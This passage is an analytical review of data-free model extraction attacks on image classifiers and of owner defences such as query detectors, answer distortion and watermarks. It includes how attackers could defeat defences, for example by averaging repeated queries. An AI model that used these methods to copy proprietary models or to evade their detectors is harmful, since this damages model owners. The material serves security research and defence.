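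Query access may limit attackers more than money does. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of practitioners in which outsiders could not query most deployed models at all. Unlimited access was the second most common answer, but some models allowed fewer than 1,000 queries, and some fewer than 100. The data-free attacks they reviewed typically used at least 100 queries for each image in the victim's training set. DFME used 20 million queries, or 400 for each CIFAR-10 training image.

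### IDEAL

Three later attacks try to use far fewer queries by training the generator on the substitute, so that every query to the victim provides a training example.

*IDEAL* (Zhang, Chen and Lyu, 2022) attacks victims that return hard labels. Its generator has nearly the same objective as the generator by Zhang, Li and colleagues described earlier. It makes images that the substitute assigns to randomly chosen classes, and a class-diversity loss keeps the batch balanced.

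1. The attacker discards the old generator and starts a new one with random weights.
2. The attacker trains it for five steps against the current substitute. With many more steps, the images would fit the substitute's peculiarities and reveal little about the victim.
3. The attacker sends the victim one batch of 250 images and trains the substitute on the answers.

A budget of 250,000 queries allows 1,000 such rounds. On CIFAR-10, the copy reached 68.8% accuracy, compared with 93.9% for the victim. Keeping the same generator throughout lowered the copy's accuracy to 55.3%, and removing the diversity loss lowered it to 62.7%. Restarting probably helps because a new generator keeps nothing learned in earlier rounds, so it cannot stay collapsed for long.

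Without the term that rewards confident predictions, accuracy fell to 10.7%, no better than guessing. Liu, Wen and colleagues had reached 88.5% with the diversity loss alone, but they used 20 million queries and soft labels. The diversity loss alone seems to work poorly when the victim returns little information and the attacker can make few queries.

### SCME

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SCME*, try to get more variety within each class. For each pair of generated images in a batch, they compare the substitute's internal representations $z_i$ and $z_j$, and penalise similarity:

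$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{intra}} = \log \sum_{i \neq j} \exp\big(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)\big)$$

This loss would penalise the generator that always drew the same red car, which the class-diversity loss would not. SCME also blends pairs of generated images before sending them to the victim, a technique called Mixup:

$$\hat{x} = \lambda x_i + (1 - \lambda) x_j$$

If the victim classifies $x_i$ as a cat and $x_j$ as a dog, some blend of the two should lie near the boundary between those classes. To check this, the researchers took 10,000 images and measured the gap between the victim's two highest probabilities, which is zero on a boundary. The average gap was 0.95 without blending and 0.87 with it. The blended images were closer to the boundaries, but the victim still classified most of them with high confidence.

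SCME used 20,000 queries for MNIST, 100,000 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 250,000 for Tiny ImageNet. Its tables report the share of adversarial examples made on the copy that fooled the victim. On CIFAR-10 with hard labels, this share was 91.3% when any wrong answer counted, but 14.2% when the victim had to give one particular wrong answer. The copies' accuracy appears only as a curve in one plot.

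### QEDG

Pei and colleagues call their hard-label attack Query Efficient Data Generation, or QEDG. Its budgets for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are the lowest of the three. To the usual term that steers each image towards a chosen class, they add a "harmony" loss, the variance of the substitute's probabilities over the $K$ classes:

$$\text{Var}(S(x)) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( S_k(x) - \frac{1}{K} \right)^2$$

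With three classes, a certain prediction of $(1, 0, 0)$ has a variance of 0.22, a prediction of $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, on the boundary between two classes, has 0.06, and a prediction with equal probabilities has zero. The loss is therefore lower at the point where all the classes meet than along the much longer boundaries between pairs of classes. Pei and colleagues add a diversity loss that pushes images of the same class apart, so that they spread along those boundaries.

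An attacker can get extra training images without extra queries by flipping or rotating images on which the victim and substitute agree, and keeping the victim's labels. The victim usually gives the altered image the same label, because images on which the models agree tend to lie further from a decision boundary. Rotating real digits could make the label wrong, since an upside-down 6 is a 9, but the generated images do not depict digits.

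Tests on CIFAR-10 with 30,000 queries give an idea of what each part contributes.

| Additions to the basic loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Harmony loss | 23.1% |
| Free altered images | 31.9% |
| Diversity loss | 40.8% |
| Harmony and diversity losses | 38.8% |
| Diversity loss and free altered images | 41.9% |
| All three | 43.8% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the diversity loss. Adding the harmony loss lowered accuracy by 2 points without the altered images and raised it by 2 points with them. Without repeated runs, there is little evidence that aiming for the boundaries helped.

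### What is lost

The next table gives accuracies with hard labels and, in brackets, the number of queries. The two methods attack different victims on some tasks.

| Task | IDEAL | QEDG |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% (25,000) | 80.2% (5,000) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.9% (100,000) | 55.0% (5,000) |
| SVHN | 87.7% (100,000) | 66.6% (30,000) |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.8% (250,000) | 43.9% (30,000) |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.0% (2 million) | 22.3% (200,000) |
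| Tiny ImageNet | 28.0% (2 million) | not tested |

A small query budget reduces accuracy slightly on digits and greatly on photographs. On CIFAR-10, DisGUIDE reached 87.9% with 8 million hard-label queries. IDEAL used 32 times fewer queries and scored 19 points lower, and QEDG used 267 times fewer and scored 44 points lower. Nobody would pay for QEDG's ten-class classifier, which is wrong more than half the time, but it could still be of some use for reconnaissance, and its queries would cost only about $30 at Rekognition's prices.

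An attacker can also save queries by copying only some of the victim's classes. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an experiment in which, with the same query budget, a partial copy did better on its chosen classes than a full copy did on all of them.

### Baselines that change from paper to paper

Each of these papers reports a large lead over earlier attacks, but the results of those earlier attacks vary widely depending on who runs them. The last column of the table gives the results that Pei and colleagues obtained.

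| Attack and task | Result elsewhere | Rerun for the QEDG paper |
|---|---|---|
| IDEAL on MNIST | 96.3% with 25,000 queries (its own paper) | 58.8% with 20,000 |
| Attack by Zhang, Li and colleagues on CIFAR-10 | 61.9% with 60,000 (its own paper) | 39.5% with 50,000 |
| DFME on CIFAR-10, hard labels | 37.9% with 250,000 (IDEAL paper) | 12.4% with 250,000 |
| DFME on MNIST, hard labels | 62.9% with 25,000 (IDEAL paper) | 22.6% with 250,000 |

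The slightly smaller budgets in the first two rows cannot plausibly explain the gaps, and in the last row DFME did far worse with ten times as many queries. The victims and substitutes differ, and DFME's settings were designed for millions of queries. Whether IDEAL beats QEDG's 80.2% on MNIST depends on which IDEAL figure is right. IDEAL's own figure is higher than QEDG's, though with five times the budget, and the figure from the rerun is much lower.

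The IDEAL paper's main claim has a similar problem. It reports that IDEAL reached 63.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 57.9% for DFME, with one fiftieth of DFME's 10 million queries. Truong and colleagues had reached 85% using DFME with about 10 million queries, but they used soft labels, as DFME was designed to do.

Even the victims can be hard to compare. The ResNet-34 that IDEAL attacked on CIFAR-100 had 89.5% accuracy, whereas the one in the DisGUIDE experiments had 77.5%. The difference suggests a different training procedure, possibly one that started from a pretrained model. Oliynyk and colleagues found that only 7 of 47 papers on stealing image classifiers state whether the victim started from pretrained weights.

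They also sorted the 47 papers by what the attacker knows: four kinds of data, three kinds of output, and whether the substitute has the victim's architecture. This gives 24 combinations, and they consider a comparison fair only between papers in the same combination. No combination contains more than 11 papers, and a quarter contain none.

### Accuracy, fidelity and attack success

Many papers report only accuracy, although reconnaissance depends on fidelity. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting both, along with the victim's accuracy. Pei and colleagues do this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects fidelity for agreement by chance:

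$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of test images on which the two models agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if their answers were unrelated. For ten equally common classes, $p_e$ is 0.1. QEDG's kappa on CIFAR-10 was 0.39, which corresponds to a fidelity of about 45%, close to its accuracy of 43.9%. The two scores are usually this close, so leaving out fidelity rarely changes which attack looks better on these tasks.

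The success rate of adversarial examples is a less reliable substitute for either. In the QEDG experiments, DFME's copy of the CIFAR-10 victim had an accuracy of 12.4%, barely better than guessing, yet about 60% of the adversarial examples made on it with the simplest method fooled the victim. On CIFAR-100, copies with accuracies between 16% and 22% had success rates of roughly 87% to 93%. Pei and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to an eighth of its range, which may be enough to make the victim misclassify many images whatever the direction of the change.

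SCME allowed changes only a quarter as large on CIFAR-10, so its 91.3% is more impressive. But without a control that adds random changes of the same size, it is unclear how much of that success is due to the copy. Comparing success rates between papers is even harder because they allow different maximum changes. Across 12 papers, Oliynyk and colleagues found maximums from 0.01 to 0.9, with pixel values typically running from 0 to 1.

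### Queries and labels that the budget leaves out

Published query budgets usually cover one successful run. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that theirs leaves out the queries needed to find good settings, which can easily outnumber those used in the attack itself. To choose the size of DisGUIDE's replay memory, Rosenthal and colleagues tried five sizes, with four runs per size and 8 million queries per run. Those 160 million queries would cost about $53,000 at Rekognition's prices, and the choice of size made almost no difference.

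An attacker could tune the method on their own model, which they can query without limit, and then attack the real victim once. This works only if settings that work well on the practice model also work well on the victim. DisGUIDE, for instance, weights its class-diversity loss five times as heavily for CIFAR-10 as for CIFAR-100, so the attacker would have to guess which practice model resembles the victim.

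A data-free attacker also has no labelled test images to judge the copy with. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge this and report the accuracy at the end of each run rather than the best accuracy during it. The two differed by at most one percentage point in their experiments (88.9% against 87.9% on CIFAR-10 with hard labels). But DisGUIDE's figure of 3.13 million queries to match DFME is the count at which the copy first reached 88.1% on test images, and an attacker without those images would not have known to stop there.

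Someone with 1,000 suitable photographs could query the victim with them and estimate the copy's fidelity to within two or three percentage points. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend counting such queries in the budget. A thousand queries would add almost nothing to a budget of 20 million, but they would equal a fifth of QEDG's budget for MNIST. Generated images can't replace the photographs, because a copy can agree with the victim on generated images and still make errors on real ones.

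### Which comparisons hold up

The most reliable comparisons come from experiments that change one part of an attack while keeping the victim, budget and label type the same. DFME compares two losses this way, MEGEX tests the effect of published gradients, and CaBaGE tests the effect of additional generators. Unreported tuning and the lack of a test set inflate the absolute accuracies, but they affect both sides of such a comparison, if not always equally.

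Some differences between papers are also too large to be due to the test conditions. With hard labels on CIFAR-100, DisGUIDE beat DFMS by 18 points, using the same architecture and budget and a victim whose accuracy was within a point of the original. The large loss of accuracy on photographs with small budgets is well supported too, because all of these papers show it.

Differences of two or three points between papers mean little. The experiments also do not establish which low-budget attack is best, because different groups' reruns rank the attacks differently.

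### Larger images and other kinds of victim

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small images. Of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, 45 attacked a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, and none attacked a vision transformer, a newer type of network. IDEAL went slightly further by testing on 12 classes of ImageNet, but with the photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. With 250,000 queries, the copy reached 58.0% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for the victim. Oliynyk and colleagues doubt that data-free attacks are currently a practical threat to models for complex, high-resolution tasks.

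The contest in principle works against any victim for which the attacker can measure disagreement and generate valid inputs. An object detector, for example, returns a list of boxes with a class for each, so the loss has to compare both positions and classes. Such outputs contain more information than a single label, which could help the attacker. Researchers have extracted detectors, image encoders, graph neural networks and driving systems, but Oliynyk and colleagues consider this work too scattered to support general conclusions.

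Tables, graphs and text are harder to generate than images because they contain discrete values. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a customer's occupation has to be one of a fixed set, and a link between two people in a network either exists or doesn't. A tiny change in the generator's parameters usually leaves its choice of value the same, so the gradient used to train it is zero. This happens at the victim's input, while hard labels cause the same problem at its output.

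One solution is for the generator to output a probability for each option. For a graph, it would output a probability for each possible link. The victim receives the most likely option, while the attacker's substitute receives the probabilities and passes a usable gradient back to the generator. The weakness is that the two models receive slightly different inputs.

Another solution is to use knowledge of what valid inputs look like instead of training a generator. Rosenthal and colleagues mention that Tasumi and colleagues (2021) used publicly known statistics to attack models of tabular data. An attacker could use such statistics to work out which ages or incomes are plausible without seeing any individual record.

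Simple models can be copied with even fewer queries. Tramèr and colleagues copied a model trained on census data and hosted on Amazon with 1,485 queries, for 15 cents. The model computed a weighted sum of its inputs and turned it into a probability. An attacker who reverses that last step gets one linear equation per query and can solve for the weights. The team used some of the queries to find out how Amazon had divided numerical inputs into ranges.

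Recommender systems take a list of items as input, such as films a customer has watched. An attacker without any customer data can build a plausible history by starting with a random film and repeatedly adding one of the victim's recommendations. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Yue and colleagues (2021) showed that recommender models can be replicated effectively using synthetic queries.

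### Language models

Text is discrete too, but an attacker can ask an existing language model to write the queries. The attacker may not need to do even this when the victim is an older language model that classifies text or answers questions about it. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* cites a 2020 attack by Krishna and colleagues in which random or unrelated text sometimes worked as queries.

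Lion (Jiang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to the contest between generator and substitute. The teacher and student answer the same instructions, and the method selects the hard ones, where the student's answers are much worse than the teacher's. A language model then writes more instructions of that kind, the student trains on the teacher's answers to them, and the loop repeats. Like DFME, Lion searches for inputs on which the two models disagree, but it does not need to pass gradients through the text, because the hard examples guide the language model that writes the new instructions.

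Lion used only 70,000 queries and, according to the survey, performed as well as ChatGPT, its teacher. This result deserves some caution because Gudibande and colleagues, cited by Oliynyk and colleagues, found that open models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style but remained much less factually accurate. A test that rewards convincing answers could miss that difference. Lion's query count also isn't comparable with DFME's 20 million, because students in this kind of work can already write and follow many instructions before the first query, while DFME's substitute starts with random weights.

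Distilling a language model requires only the stronger model's outputs. A company can collect these with prompts written by people or taken from existing datasets, so it does not need to train a query generator. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. That accusation is not evidence that any of these companies trained a query generator.

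## How model owners detect or blunt synthetic queries

A model's owner can act against extraction when a query arrives, when the answer goes out, while training the model, or after a copy has appeared. Most defences against generated queries exploit the fact that a generator trained to make the original and the copy disagree produces images that honest customers would hardly ever send.

### Checking the queries

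In 2019, Juuti and colleagues proposed PRADA, which records the distance from each new query to the nearest earlier query from the same customer. They assumed that these distances follow a bell curve for honest customers, so PRADA raises an alarm when a statistical test shows that the distances clearly depart from one. An attacker can hide by spreading the attack over many accounts or by adding dummy queries that restore the bell curve, though the dummy queries use up budget.

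*FDINet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the victim's internal activations to detect malicious queries. For each class, it picks as anchors the training images that the victim classifies most confidently. It measures how far a query's activations lie from those of the anchors, and a small classifier trained on these distances decides whether the query is malicious. The paper reports 100% detection accuracy against DFME. On traffic signs, 50 queries were enough to raise an alarm with an average confidence of 96%. Queries from the same attack also give similar distances, which allowed the method to identify accounts working together with over 91% accuracy.

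*FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) evaluates each query separately, so it doesn't matter which account sent it. The method is designed for intrusion detectors, classifiers that look for attacks in the network traffic of energy systems. An attacker with a copy of such a detector could adjust malicious traffic until the copy classified it as harmless.

FlowGuard estimates how probable a query is among the data on which the owner trained the victim. It uses a flow, a network that gradually moves random noise until it becomes a realistic input. To check a query $x$, FlowGuard runs this movement backwards to find the noise $z_0$ from which $x$ would have come, and computes

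$$\log p(x) = \log p_0(z_0) - \int_0^1 \text{tr}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right) dt$$

where $p_0$ is the bell-curve density of the noise and $f$ is the velocity that the flow has learned. The integral corrects for stretching. If the flow doubles all distances along a line, for example, the density there halves. FlowGuard blocks the query if $\log p(x)$ falls below a threshold, which the owner sets using legitimate queries.

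In the published test, Schwarzer and colleagues trained the flow on CIFAR-10 images, not energy data, and protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with 85.0% accuracy. For each attack, they checked 200 generated images and 200 real ones. The table gives the share of images that each defence flagged.

| Images | PRADA | FDINet | FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE, one account | 84.0% | 54.5% | 96.5% |
| MAZE, 100 accounts | 0% | 50.0% | 96.5% |
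| DisGUIDE, one account | 83.3% | 100% | 100% |
| DisGUIDE, 100 accounts | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Real images (false alarms) | 0% | 53.0% | 17.0% |

PRADA fell to zero largely because the test spread 200 queries over 100 accounts, leaving two per account, too few to test any distribution. An attack with 8 million queries over the same 100 accounts would send 80,000 from each, giving PRADA plenty of distances to test. With one account, PRADA may have missed only the first thirty or so queries, before it had collected enough to run its test.

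FDINet flagged about half of MAZE's queries and about half of the real images, so it could not tell them apart. Yao and colleagues had tested it on other attacks, basing each decision on several queries. Pooling queries would probably not help much against MAZE, because the scores of individual queries separated attack from honest use no better than chance.

FlowGuard's main drawback is its false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 queries came from an attacker, FlowGuard would block about 97 of them and 1,683 queries from honest customers. A lower threshold would have removed the false alarms in the DisGUIDE test, where the attack's scores hardly overlapped with those of real images, but MAZE's scores overlapped more.

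Schwarzer and colleagues ran each condition once and do not report how long they trained the generators. They used 200 queries, fewer than a single batch in DisGUIDE. Images from a barely trained generator may be easier to spot than images generated late in an attack, when most of the query budget is used.

### Changing the answers

The simplest change to the answers is to return only the top class, but DisGUIDE and similar attacks work without probabilities. An owner who wants to keep selling probabilities can distort them. Prediction Poisoning, for example, chooses the distortion that turns the training gradient of the attacker's substitute model as far as possible from the direction the undistorted probabilities would give. The owner does not have the substitute, so they must estimate its gradients with another network.

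Wang, Shen and colleagues tested this defence on CIFAR-10 in *Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training* (2023). They let it change each answer by an $\ell_1$ distance of up to 1.0, which is enough to turn $(0.95, 0.03, 0.02)$ into $(0.45, 0.30, 0.25)$. The accuracy of DFME's copy fell from 87.4% to 78.1%, while DFMS-HL's copy, which is trained using only the top class, lost less than a percentage point. The victim's own accuracy hardly changed, but customers who rely on the probabilities, perhaps to pass uncertain cases to a person, would get misleading numbers.

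Distorting only the answers to unfamiliar inputs should harm fewer customers than distorting every answer. Adaptive Misinformation detects queries that look unfamiliar and returns misleading answers to them. The Ensemble of Diverse Models uses several models that give dissimilar answers to unfamiliar inputs, so an attacker gets inconsistent labels, but the owner has to store all of the models. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* cites evidence that such defences make the service less useful and that an attacker can defeat them by adapting the queries.

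Gurve, Behera and colleagues (2024), in *MisGUIDE*, try to reduce the harm to honest customers by misleading only some of the time.

1. A vision transformer, an image classifier that the owner has trained further on the victim's data, turns the query into a list of features $q$.
2. The defence measures how far $q$ lies from the nearest class, where $\mu_c$ is the average of the features for class $c$ and $\Sigma_c$ describes how they vary:

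$$d(q) = \min_c \, (q - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (q - \mu_c)$$

3. If $d(q)$ exceeds a threshold, the defence returns random scores with probability $p$ and the victim's true answer otherwise.

The matrix $\Sigma_c^{-1}$ makes unusual deviations count for more. A deviation of 3 in a feature that normally varies by 1 adds 9 to the distance, while the same deviation in an independent feature that normally varies by 3 adds only 1.

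Gurve and colleagues recommend $p = 0.7$. Their pseudocode compares $p$ with a normally distributed random number, which would randomise half of the flagged answers even at $p = 0$. A uniform random number fits their description. The table gives the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 copies, and its last row gives the accuracy that honest customers get.

| Attack | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | MisGUIDE |
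|---|---|---|---|
| DFME, soft labels | 88.4% | 14.0% | 22.5% |
| DisGUIDE, soft labels | 94.2% | 13.4% | 24.3% |
| DisGUIDE, hard labels | 87.5% | 22.6% | 27.3% |
| Honest customers | 95.5% | 77.2% | 91.8% |

MisGUIDE ruins the copies but lowers accuracy for honest customers by 3.7 points. If the photographs it flags are typical, it must flag about 6% of these customers' photographs to cause this loss. Adaptive Misinformation lowers accuracy by 18.3 points. It gives misleading answers to every flagged query, while MisGUIDE does so for 70% of them, but that difference is too small to explain the larger loss. Its detector probably flagged far more photographs, and a less strict setting might have narrowed the gap between the two defences.

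The detector is also a better classifier than the model it protects. Gurve and colleagues report that their vision transformer classifies CIFAR-10 with 98.1% accuracy, compared with the victim's 95.5%. The owner has to run this detector on every query, and could sell access to it instead of the victim. The defence would be more convincing if it worked equally well with a detector that needed less compute or classified less accurately than the victim.

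### Training the victim to resist

Wang and colleagues avoid having to decide which queries are malicious. Their method, MeCo, adds a small random change to every query before the victim classifies it. A second network, $h$, chooses the change from the query $x$ and some random noise $r$. The owner trains $h$ together with the victim so that the change hardly affects familiar images:

$$\min_{V,\,h} \; \sup_{\mu} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mu} \, \mathcal{L}\big(V(x + h(x, r)),\, y\big)$$

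Here $y$ is the correct class. The worst case, $\sup_\mu$, covers all image distributions $\mu$ close to the training data, because customers' photographs will differ somewhat from the owner's. A further condition limits how much $h$ may change the victim's probabilities on average. In practice, each training round shifts the images slightly to make them harder, adds the random change, and updates both networks. Training for the worst case raised the victim's accuracy by more than 5 points compared with training without it.

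Nothing in this training protects the answers to strange images, so the random changes can affect them much more. They also disrupt gradient estimation. An attacker who uses forward differences now gets

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}(x + \epsilon u + v_1) - \mathcal{L}(x + v_2)}{\epsilon} \, u$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the changes that $h$ made to the two queries. Suppose that the true loss rises by 0.0001 over a step of $\epsilon = 0.001$, and that the random changes alter it by 0.01. The attacker should measure a slope of 0.1, but the error in the measurement is about 10.

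*Dynamic Neural Fortresses* (Luan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a successor to MeCo, adds small classifiers, called exits, at several depths of an existing network. A query leaves at the first exit whose prediction is confident enough. The method trains the exits on familiar images and simulated unfamiliar ones, so that unfamiliar images tend to leave early. Early exits give poor answers because the early layers detect little more than simple patterns. In the paper's test, 55% of the attack queries left at the first exit. The defence also roughly halved the victim's computing time, since most queries skip the later layers.

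The table gives the accuracy of each copy, with the victim model's accuracy for honest customers in brackets. In the last row, the attacker sends borrowed photographs to a classifier of 200 bird species.

| Attack | No defence | MeCo | Dynamic Neural Fortresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME on CIFAR-10, soft labels | 87.4% (94.9%) | 51.7% (94.2%) | 53.9% (94.3%) |
| DFME on CIFAR-100, soft labels | 58.7% (76.7%) | 29.6% (75.4%) | 18.0% (78.7%) |
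| DFMS-HL on CIFAR-10, hard labels | 84.7% (94.9%) | 76.9% (94.2%) | 76.5% (94.3%) |
| DFMS-HL on CIFAR-100, hard labels | 72.6% (76.7%) | 59.3% (75.4%) | 53.0% (78.7%) |
| Borrowed photographs on bird species, soft labels | 55.5% (81.2%) | 51.3% (79.4%) | 15.3% (80.1%) |

Both defences affect honest customers very little, but they were much weaker against DFMS-HL than against DFME. On CIFAR-10, MeCo reduced the substitute's accuracy by 36 points under DFME and by 8 under DFMS-HL. DFMS-HL trains its generator on the substitute, so noise in the victim's answers cannot corrupt the generator's gradients directly. It also uses an image prior and hard labels, either of which might explain the difference. Testing the defences against DisGUIDE with soft labels would help separate these causes, but neither group tested that attack.

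Wang (2024), in *Training a Secure Model Against Data-Free Model Extraction*, trains the victim model so that its answers to simulated unfamiliar images are sensitive to small changes in its weights, while its answers to familiar images stay stable.

### Natural queries are harder to flag

Without an image prior, the generator's images are easy for these defences to flag, but a good prior requires related photographs, which a data-free attacker does not have.

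Defences are weaker against an attacker who has natural-looking images. *DiMEx* (2026) replaces the untrained generator with a diffusion model, whose queries look natural enough to evade detectors such as PRADA. In the table above, MeCo had little effect on the attack that used borrowed photographs. Wang and colleagues explain that MeCo makes smaller changes to queries that resemble the training data, because it must protect honest customers.

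Queries that look like photographs can still be detected. MisGUIDE's detector compares features that reflect what an image shows. Given one photograph from CIFAR-10 and one from CIFAR-100, it rates the CIFAR-100 image as less familiar 98% of the time. FlowGuard may be easier to fool with images borrowed from other datasets, because it blocks only queries with a low probability. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that density models can assign a higher probability to images of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs they were trained on.

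Photographs of the subjects the model classifies are the hardest queries to block. If an attacker sends ordinary pictures of cats to an animal classifier, a detector that rejects them will also reject paying customers' queries. The sequence of queries may then be the only clue left. *DiMEx* proposes a defence that tracks how queries drift as the attacker optimises them, and reports that it reduces the attack's success rate to 21.6%. Spreading the attack over many accounts would presumably weaken this defence, because it depends on a history of queries.

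*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* recommends combining several defences and matching them to the kind of queries the attacker sends. Filtering out unnatural images could be effective for a victim model trained on rare data, because few attackers will have suitable real images to send instead. It offers much less protection to a classifier of everyday objects.

### Attackers who know the defence

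A defence tested only against a fixed attack may seem stronger than it is. DFME's generator, for example, was never trained to evade a detector. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the generator to produce images to which FlowGuard assigns a high probability. Such a generator might find fewer disagreements, but the published detection rates do not measure how many fewer.

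Some groups have tested attackers who adapt, but an adaptation is informative only if it helps the attacker. Wang and colleagues tested two adaptations that worked less well than the original attack. The copy's accuracy fell from 51.7% to 25.8% when the attacker also added random changes to the queries, and to 41.2% when the attacker ignored the probabilities and used only the top class.

Sending the same image several times is a more promising response to a randomised defence. Averaging the answers would reduce the random part of MeCo's error, though not any consistent bias. MisGUIDE, as published, is easier to exploit. With soft labels, it returns the victim's true answer about 30% of the time. That answer is always identical, whereas random scores almost never repeat, so the first answer to appear twice is the true one. This takes about seven queries on average. With hard labels and ten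 classes, it returns the true class 37% of the time and each other class 7%, so the most common label in twenty repeats will usually be the true one.

The owner could prevent this by always giving the same answer to the same image, and the attacker could respond by changing a few pixels. Even if the attacker succeeds, an attack that needed 20 million queries might now need 140 million. Reporting how many extra queries a defence adds to a successful attack would be more useful than reporting the accuracy of a copy made with an unchanged attack and query budget.

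Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that extraction is inevitable, even if the victim returns only hard labels and randomises them. Their argument gives a theoretical reason to expect that defences can make extraction harder but not prevent it. They count an attack as successful if, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the copy's error is at most $\varepsilon$. They treat extraction as active learning, so a suitable learning algorithm needs only a finite number of queries, $q(\varepsilon, \delta)$, to succeed.

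The earlier example of a hidden threshold shows why randomly giving wrong answers does not prevent extraction. Ten correct answers locate the threshold to within 0.001. Suppose the victim gives the wrong answer 40% of the time, at random and independently on each query. The attacker can ask each question 200 times and take the majority answer, which gets all ten right about 97% of the time. The defence increases the number of queries from 10 to 2,000, but the attacker can still find the threshold.

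The argument assumes that the attacker has a suitable learning algorithm and can afford the queries, and that the defended model remains useful. An owner who answered every query at random would reveal nothing, but nobody would pay for the service. Inevitable extraction may still be expensive, because $q$ may be enormous for a large neural network. Zhao and colleagues consider current theory insufficient to quantify how hard a model is to extract under given constraints. The result rules out perfect protection for a useful model, but defences could still make copying more expensive than training a new model.

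### Marks that survive copying

An owner who cannot prevent copying may still be able to prove it afterwards. A watermark is a set of unusual inputs that the owner has trained the victim to answer in a particular way. If a suspicious model gives the same answers, it is probably a copy. But a substitute learns only from the attacker's queries, which may not resemble the watermark inputs. *DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the frequent loss of watermarks based on abstract art or added noise to this mismatch.

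They build their mark from the victim's ordinary task, so that a substitute is likely to learn both together.

1. The owner groups the classes by their features and picks four that together represent the whole task.
2. The owner shrinks one image from each of the four classes and combines them into a single picture. These pictures all get the same label, the class that an unmarked model would be least likely to give.
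3. The owner trains the victim on normal and marked images. An extra loss pulls the outputs for images with the same label together and pushes those for different labels apart.
4. The owner makes a practice copy and keeps the marked pictures that both the victim and this copy recognise but an unmarked model does not.

The owner checks a suspicious model by sending it the selected pictures. Yang and colleagues treat the model as stolen if it gives the chosen label for more than 20% of them. The mark lowered the victim's accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of three tasks, and properly trained unmarked models never gave the chosen label. The table shows how well the mark survived copying.

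| Victim's task | Attack | Accuracy of the copy | Mark recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | DFME, soft labels | 70.0% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | DFME, hard labels | 68.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | DFME, soft labels | 25.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | DFME, hard labels | 16.7% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | DFME, soft labels | 3.5% | 34.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | DFME, hard labels | 5.2% | 75.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Borrowed photographs, soft labels | 75.9% | 98.8% |
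| CIFAR-10 | Borrowed photographs, hard labels | 67.0% | 74.7% |

Every copy passes the 20% threshold, but the DFME copies of the two CIFAR victims barely work. Such a copy may pass by accident, since a model that put every image into the chosen class would score 100%. Poor copies can also give misleading results on another mark in the same experiments, which is based on added noise. A Fashion-MNIST copy with 18% accuracy scored 88% on that mark, while a copy with 69% accuracy, made with borrowed photographs, scored only 2%.

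To rule out this explanation, Yang and colleagues would need to test DFME copies of an unmarked victim, and those copies should not recognise the pictures. The results on Fashion-MNIST and with borrowed photographs are better evidence, because the copies in those experiments work reasonably well. A test against DisGUIDE, whose copies are much more accurate, would show whether the mark also survives a successful data-free attack on photographs.

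Thieves may also try to remove the mark. Yang and colleagues gradually reduced the precision of the weights in a copy of a CIFAR-10 model. At 4 bits per weight, the copy still had 70% accuracy and recognised 99% of the marked pictures. At 3 bits, recognition fell to 38%, but accuracy also fell to 12%, which made the copy useless. Pruning and further training also failed to remove the mark from copies that still worked well.

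A watermark does not prevent extraction, and the owner can test for it only in models that accept outside queries. A thief who sells access to the copy therefore risks detection, but one who wants it only to prepare adversarial examples can keep it on a private computer, where the owner cannot test it.
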